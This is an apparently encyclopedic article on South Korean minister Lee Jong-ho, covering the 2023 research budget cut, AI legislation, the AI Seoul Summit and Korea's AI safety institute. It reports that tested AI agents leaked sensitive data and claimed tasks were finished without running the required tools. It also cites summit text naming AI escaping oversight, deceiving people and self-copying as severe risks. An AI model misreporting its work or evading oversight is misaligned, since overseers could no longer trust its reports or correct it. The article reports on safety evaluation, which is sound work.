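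Lee never apologised for the cut itself. In August he said he felt "a strong sense of responsibility" for failing to prevent the waste. On 18 December he went a little further and called it "regrettable" that the ministry had not communicated enough with scientists, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho*.

Four days later, after the Assembly had passed the budget, he described the cut as "the pain involved in transitioning to a new system". He compared research money to sunlight through a magnifying glass, which burns a hole in paper only when focused on one spot. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT's Budget for Next Year Decreases by 1.6%* also reports he insisted that neither he, the president nor the ministry had ever used the word "cartel" about the country's researchers. He said the cut had nothing to do with any cartel.

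This is hard to reconcile with his statement in August, when he promised to stop "vested interest cartels from regaining their foothold" in research. He didn't say then that the cartels were made up of researchers, so the first half of the denial is narrowly defensible. But his ministry had announced the cuts and the fight against cartels together, so the second half is not.

### Who made the cut

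A different account came out in October 2025, after Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party had become president and the ministry had set up a task force to find out how the cut had happened. According to the task force's interim findings, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Paek Kyunghoon*, Lee Jong-ho's ministry had drafted a budget of 25.4 trillion won for the major programmes, slightly more than in 2023. It had planned to restructure over a tenth of the spending and put the savings back into research.

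After Yoon's order in June, the president's economic secretary, Choi Sang-mok, told the ministry to start again from 10 trillion won, roughly the 2008 level, and add back what it could justify. On 20 July the president's office set the figure at 17.4 trillion. The ministry argued for more and got 21.5 trillion.

Internal documents support the account, though the ministry had good reason to blame someone else and a government hostile to Yoon ran the inquiry. The documents date Choi's instruction to 6 July 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *No Jongmyeon Unveils the Truth Behind R&D Budget Cuts*. That was four days before Lee told reporters he didn't yet know about cuts to the institutes. He may have been avoiding the question, or the figures for each institute may not have existed yet.

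If the task force is right, Lee's ministry did not want a smaller budget and recovered 4.1 trillion won of the deeper cut. That would make Lee less responsible for the size of the cut than his critics assumed in 2023. He still chose to defend it as a reform for months, without giving scientists the list of reasons they were asking for. The reports credit the ministry with the arguments for more money but do not name him.

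### The damage and the reversal

The ministry later surveyed 33,156 projects that were due to continue into 2024. 정 (2026) reported in *윤석열의 'R&D 예산 삭감' 폭거, 재발 방지 대책이 없다?* that 23,155 of them, about 70%, lost an average of about a third of their funding, and that the number of participating researchers fell by 8,631. The cuts reached far more projects than the 108 programmes in the August announcement would suggest. Lee's assurance that work would go on without setbacks turned out to be wrong.

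Hong Sung-ju, a researcher at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, said in August 2026 that the cut hit newcomers and less established researchers hardest, while the large, established performers were relatively safe (정, 2026, *R&D, 개혁·개혁 외치는데 제자리로 돌아오는 이유는?*). This is almost the opposite of what a campaign against cartels was supposed to do. In Hong's view, the programmes that survived were the ones with the strongest arguments in their own defence. The government also abolished a line of small basic-research grants, which returned only in September 2026, according to a column by 정.

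The government began to reverse the research cuts while Lee was still minister. In March 2024 a senior official promised a larger research budget for 2025, according to Daum's *Ministry of Science vows to increase R&D budget in 2025*. That budget came to 29.6 trillion won, slightly more than in 2023 under the newer counting method. The next government raised it to 35.5 trillion for 2026 and has proposed 39.5 trillion for 2027. A bill before the Assembly to guard against another sudden cut would only require the government to "make efforts" to spend 5% of its budget on research, and the 2027 proposal comes to 4.8%, as 정 (2026) noted in *R&D 예산 삭감 '후폭풍'…방지대책 어디까지*.

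Lee was right when he said at the August 2023 briefing that stretching the budget was easy but changing the system was difficult, a remark reported in Daum's *Careful approach needed for R&D budget*. Three years later, a researchers' union made a similar complaint about his successors, comparing the record budget to pouring water into a jar with no bottom (정, 2026, *R&D 예산은 최대, 정책은⋯"밑 빠진 독에 물 붓기"*). However, the union wanted better pay and a single body in charge of research funding, and did not want the cuts to return.

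### Digital rights and the AI bill

The Digital Bill of Rights, published on 25 September 2023, was another of Yoon's projects. He had outlined it in speeches in New York and Paris, and Lee's ministry drafted it. It has 28 articles and rests on five principles: freedom and rights, fair access, safety and trust, innovation, and human well-being. It supports people's control over their own data and their right to ask for an alternative to a digital service. On safety, it calls for technology to be developed and used ethically and for ways to manage the risks.

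The Bill is a non-binding charter, so people can't go to court if they think a company has broken it. It came out a month after the budget cut. In October, Ko Min-jung, a Democratic Party lawmaker, pointed out that Yoon had just promised the United Nations that he would help close the digital divide, while his government was cutting money for digital learning centres and for making self-service kiosks easier to use.

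Binding rules for AI took longer. In February 2023 a subcommittee of the National Assembly merged seven proposals into one AI framework bill. Besides supporting the industry, the bill would mainly require companies to warn people about high-risk AI, take steps to make it trustworthy, and mark content made by generative AI. Lee's ministry wanted the Assembly to pass it quickly, arguing in the April 2024 initiative that a law would help Korea shape international rules and let companies plan their investments.

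Civil-society groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected to the bill's principle of allowing new AI first and regulating it afterwards. A company can correct a bad film recommendation later, but someone turned down for a job or a loan by a faulty system has already been harmed. Supporters replied that nobody could write good rules in advance for a technology changing so fast, and that strict rules would hold back Korean firms trying to catch up with American rivals.

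The bill stalled and lapsed when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024, a week after the AI Seoul Summit. A new Assembly passed an AI framework law on 26 December 2024, four months after Lee left, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It kept the bill's duties to warn people and to label AI content, and added safety requirements for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. The law remains in force in late 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so it is too early to tell how well it works.

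### The space agency and the fourth mobile operator

The Korea AeroSpace Administration opened in the southern city of Sacheon on 27 May 2024. Yoon had promised a space agency in his campaign, and Lee's ministry prepared it. The parties were still arguing about the agency in October 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Science and ICT Committee Focuses on R&D and Fake News* (2023). The Assembly passed the law needed to create it in January 2024.

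The ministry tried to bring in a fourth mobile operator to put pressure on the existing three, but the attempt failed. In January 2024 a new company, Stage X, won a set of radio frequencies at auction with a bid of 430.1 billion won. The ministry cancelled the award on 31 July because Stage X had not raised the capital it had promised. The ministry could reasonably be blamed for not checking the company's finances more carefully before the auction.

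### His replacement

In July 2024 Yoon nominated Yoo Sang-im, a professor of materials engineering at Seoul National University, to succeed Lee. Yoo took office on 16 August. He too said he felt a great responsibility to reform the research system, so the change of minister did not mean Yoon had given up on the reform, even though research funding was being restored.

Later ministers have been more willing than Lee to admit fault. Paek Kyunghoon, who followed Yoo, apologised in October 2025 to everyone the cuts had affected. In May 2026 the budget minister, Park Hongkeun, said the government had lost researchers' trust by cutting without enough review or communication (Asia Business Daily, *Park Hongkeun*). Lee had conceded the poor communication in December 2023, but not the lack of review.

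## The AI Seoul Summit and Lee's public views on AI risk

Lee's part in international talks on AI began at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ministers from 28 countries met company heads and researchers at the summit. In a speech on what policymakers could do about AI's risks, Lee said that AI must be made reliable and safe "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology", according to The Korea Times' *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* (2023). He also presented the Digital Bill of Rights and called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations.

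Lee also argued for AI chips that use less power, because AI was consuming so much electricity and causing carbon emissions. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023) reports that many countries showed interest. In separate meetings with other governments, the Korean delegation favoured minimal regulation, to avoid holding back the industry. It also asked for support for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo.

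South Korea agreed to co-host a follow-up with the UK. It was then planned as a "mini virtual summit" to review progress after six months, before a full summit in France. Back in Seoul on 7 November, Lee promised to look closely at two ideas raised at Bletchley, a framework for testing AI safety and an AI safety research institute, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*.

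### What Lee co-hosted

By the following spring the video conference had grown into a two-day event. President Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired an online leaders' session on the evening of 21 May 2024. The next day Lee and Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, hosted the ministers' session in person, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. They met at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, a state research institute in Seoul.

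Lee was therefore co-host of the second day, though his ministry also helped to prepare the summit as a whole. The two days are easy to mix up because they produced several texts with similar names:

| Text | Occasion | Who agreed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders' session, 21 May | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science | Leaders' session, 21 May | The same group, as an annex to the Declaration |
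| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | First day, 21 May | 16 AI companies |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers' session, 22 May | 27 countries and the EU |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | AI Global Forum, 22 May | 14 companies |

In the Declaration, the leaders at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) backed cooperation between AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) lists the parties as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

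The 16 companies came from Korea, the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe. They promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced ("frontier") models before the summit in France, unless they had already done so. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, Donelan described this as setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". The 14-company pledge, made at a forum on the sidelines of the summit, was much vaguer. Samsung, Naver, Google, OpenAI and others promised to develop AI responsibly and share its benefits.

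Delegations from 19 countries, the EU and the United Nations attended the ministers' session. Chinese officials took part in the safety discussions, but China was not among the signatories. It had signed the Bletchley declaration six months earlier, and the British government did not explain why China did not sign this one. If the other 18 countries present all signed, nine more must have signed without sending a delegation.

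### The Ministerial Statement

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) contains no binding commitments. The ministers "recognize", "encourage" and "plan to collaborate", and they set up no body to check whether countries follow through.

The safety part is the most specific. Its main idea is a threshold, the point at which a frontier model would pose a severe risk if nobody took precautions. A working threshold needs a dangerous ability, a way to measure it, a level that counts as too much, and a decision about what happens when a model reaches that level. The ministers made a start on the first of these by naming two abilities:

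- **Weapons:** giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
- **Escaping oversight:** getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

The countries left the measurements, levels and consequences to later work with companies, academics and civil society, and aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. Computer Weekly's headline, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, overstated the agreement, since the countries had only agreed to work towards such lines.

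The ministers supported credible outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. They wanted AI safety institutes to share good practice and test data, and to jointly write testing guidelines that account for different languages and cultures.

On innovation, they promised to make AI resources easier to get for small companies, start-ups and universities while protecting intellectual property. They also wanted more AI in public services, manufacturing, logistics and finance. On sustainability, they asked companies to consider how much energy their AI uses, and encouraged low-power AI chips and environmentally friendly data centres.

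Lee probably contributed to the chip passage, since he had made the same argument at Bletchley and had worked on such chips himself, but no published account credits him with it. *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (Philippine News Agency, 2024) reports that his ministry called the passage part of South Korea's vision for AI and semiconductors. The passage also suited the commercial aims of the government's AI-Semiconductor Initiative.

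The inclusivity part is about sharing AI's benefits, including with vulnerable groups. The ministers promised more AI education, support for developing countries that want to design their own systems, and joint work on problems such as climate change and global health.

### Two objections to the summit

The Bletchley summit had been about safety. People mainly worried about severe risks could object that adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda in Seoul left less time for those risks and let governments count promoting their own industries as progress.

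The organisers deliberately widened the agenda. Song Sang-hoon, a senior official in Lee's ministry, said before the summit that Korea would present three goals, "expanding beyond AI safety alone" (Asia Business Daily, *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*). The foreign minister, Cho Tae-yeol, argued afterwards that these goals gave international AI initiatives a common direction. A wider agenda also gives countries without frontier models more reason to keep attending, although Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all signed the Bletchley text without that incentive. Despite the wider agenda, safety still got the most detailed treatment in the Ministerial Statement.

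Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor who gave a keynote speech at the forum on 22 May, raised the opposite objection. "Risks are a function of the application, not the technology," he said. He wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI, such as medical devices or deepfakes, and leave general-purpose language models alone. He warned that people would lose access to AI if governments regulated the models themselves, and he was especially concerned about open-source models.

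The ministers had taken the opposite view, tying severe risks to what a model can do. Ng's rule works well when a company builds a product for one purpose. It is harder to apply to a general model that anyone can ask for help with a weapon, and it hardly fits a model that escapes oversight, because nobody chose that application. His point about open-source models is stronger, since the ministers did not mention them.

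The voluntary pledges also have an obvious weakness. Each company writes its own framework and judges whether it has complied, and a company that breaks its promise risks only its reputation. The British government praised the summit as the start of "Phase Two" of AI safety, but this was its own event, so the praise warrants some caution.

### What Lee said about AI risk

In April 2024, in the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, Lee said that AI was advancing at "an unprecedented pace that exceeds our expectations". He wanted global rules so that people would benefit from AI, and hoped the summit would strengthen cooperation on innovation and inclusion as well as safety.

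In his welcoming remarks on 22 May, he again spoke about the speed of progress, saying that generative AI had advanced faster than expected in the six months since Bletchley. He said the ministers would discuss what governments should do to "secure resilience against the adverse effects and side effects of AI" and to make its development sustainable, according to Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*. Resilience here seems to have meant coping with fairly ordinary harms. Asia Business Daily reported in *"Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted* that the side effects on the session's agenda were in energy, the environment and employment.

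Lee was most direct about AI risk at the closing briefing. After praising companies such as OpenAI and Google for their innovations, he said that "we cannot ignore our anxiety over associated risks to our society". He announced a Korean AI safety institute and said the country would work on international standards and on ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks. Daum News reported his remarks in *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). The automatic summary at the top of that page follows Lee's words directly with a remark about telling good applications from bad ones, but Ng made that remark.

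In his closing statement, Lee promised to share successful examples of low-power chips to limit AI's effects on energy and the environment. He also hoped for a "Seoul Effect", a play on the "Bletchley effect" that Donelan often mentioned.

The risks Lee himself named were mostly electricity use and emissions, though the watermarks implied fake content as well. None of his reported remarks mentions loss of control, biological weapons or a catastrophe, even though he chaired the session that adopted a text on the first two. This doesn't show that he dismissed those dangers, because newspapers quoted only a few sentences from each speech, and a host welcoming two dozen delegations has reasons to speak generally.

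Lee's Bletchley remark is the best evidence of how he weighed safety against growth. In it, he said that safety must not get in the way of development, and he is not on record naming a case in which development should slow down for safety's sake. A single translated sentence is limited evidence, but it fits his delegation's preference for minimal regulation. It also fits his job, since his ministry was responsible for both making AI safe and growing the industry.

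Much of what Lee said was government policy. Yoon also supported a UN body for AI when he addressed the Bletchley summit by video, and it was Yoon who pressed for a network of safety institutes at the leaders' session in Seoul. In his *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the president spoke of expanding the discussion from Bletchley, as Lee and Song did. Lee came closest to expressing a personal view when he argued for low-power chips, his own research field.

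His reported remarks since leaving office, from October 2024, are about Samsung and the chip industry, so they don't show what he thinks about AI risk when he isn't speaking for a government.

### The Korean AI safety institute

The institute was Lee's most concrete promise. It opened on 27 November 2024, six months after the summit and more than three months after he left the cabinet. It is part of ETRI, the government laboratory where Lee had worked in the 1990s. The idea came from abroad, since Sunak and the American vice president, Kamala Harris, had both presented plans for such institutes at Bletchley. In a report for South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, 유, 노 and colleagues say the government made its own plan official at the Seoul summit. Lee deserves credit for announcing the institute and for his ministry's planning, but it opened under his successor.

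A week before the institute opened, South Korea had become one of ten founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes, launched in San Francisco. Leaders at the Seoul summit had called for this kind of cooperation. The network soon lost momentum. After a change of government in the United States, it had no settled leadership from the Paris summit in February 2025 until July, according to slides by Korea AISI, as the South Korean institute calls itself.

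The institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026 but published only the models' names and the kinds of test, which made it hard for outsiders to judge its work. People in the industry suspected that it did not want to show how far Korean models were behind American ones (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*).

The institute became more open in June 2026, when it published detailed results from a joint study with Singapore's institute. The two institutes tested whether AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, leak sensitive data while following normal instructions. Agents that were good at their tasks still mishandled data in many cases, and some reported jobs as finished when they had not run the required tools. The report refers to the models as A, B and C. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would publish as much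 as possible from then on unless a company refused.

The institute has few resources, according to 김 (2026) in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*. In September 2026 it had six people to run technical tests on models and five servers with graphics processors, two of them rented. Its budget for the year was 8.9 billion won, against about 23 billion for its American counterpart and 122 billion for the British one, which employs more than 100 technical staff. The figures come from Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party lawmaker. He wants the institute to have its own budget and control over hiring, independent of ETRI. He was arguing for more money, but the gap with Britain is too wide to be explained by how he counted.

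Another lawmaker, Lee Ju-hee, compared the ministry's spending on AI safety with its spending on AI performance and infrastructure. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that the proposed figures for 2027 are 27.4 billion won for safety and 6.149 trillion won for performance and infrastructure, a ratio of 1 to 224. In 2024 the ratio was 1 to 36. The comparison is a little unfair, because graphics processors cost far more than testers, and a single project to buy servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won. Spending on safety is due to rise by 36%. In Lee's favour, the ministry had no budget classed as AI safety in 2023, and its first came in 2024, in the budget passed while he was minister.

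Besides money, the institute needs access to models before their release. In a November 2026 interview, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), Kim Myung-joo said that companies don't invite the institute to test a model just because it would like to, and that it needs diplomacy and new rules to get this access. The institute has cooperation agreements with OpenAI and, through the ministry, with Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but these evidently don't guarantee access. It also can't stop a release. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it.

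The institute still does work that foreign institutes are unlikely to do for Korea. The same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so a good score abroad doesn't establish how it will behave for Korean users. The institute has assessed models from the government's programme to build Korean foundation models, and has helped check AI systems for Kakao and the National Assembly before they went into use. Kim Myung-joo has also asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, so that an agent that misbehaves during a test can't damage other systems.

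### The thresholds after Seoul

The ministers had wanted proposals on severe risks in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. By then, several companies, including Naver, had published safety frameworks, and a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had finished the international scientific report on AI safety that the ministers had asked for. But each company had set its own risk limits, and the report reviewed the evidence rather than making proposals.

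The governments did not agree on shared thresholds in Paris. About 60 countries adopted a joint declaration there, but the United States and the UK, Lee's partner in Seoul, declined to sign it, according to Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue*. There is no sign that the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced shared thresholds either.

Low-power technology stayed on Korea's agenda longer. In Paris, Lee's successor, Yoo Sang-im, told other governments that AI's power consumption was rising fast and needed a technical solution, much as Lee had at Bletchley.
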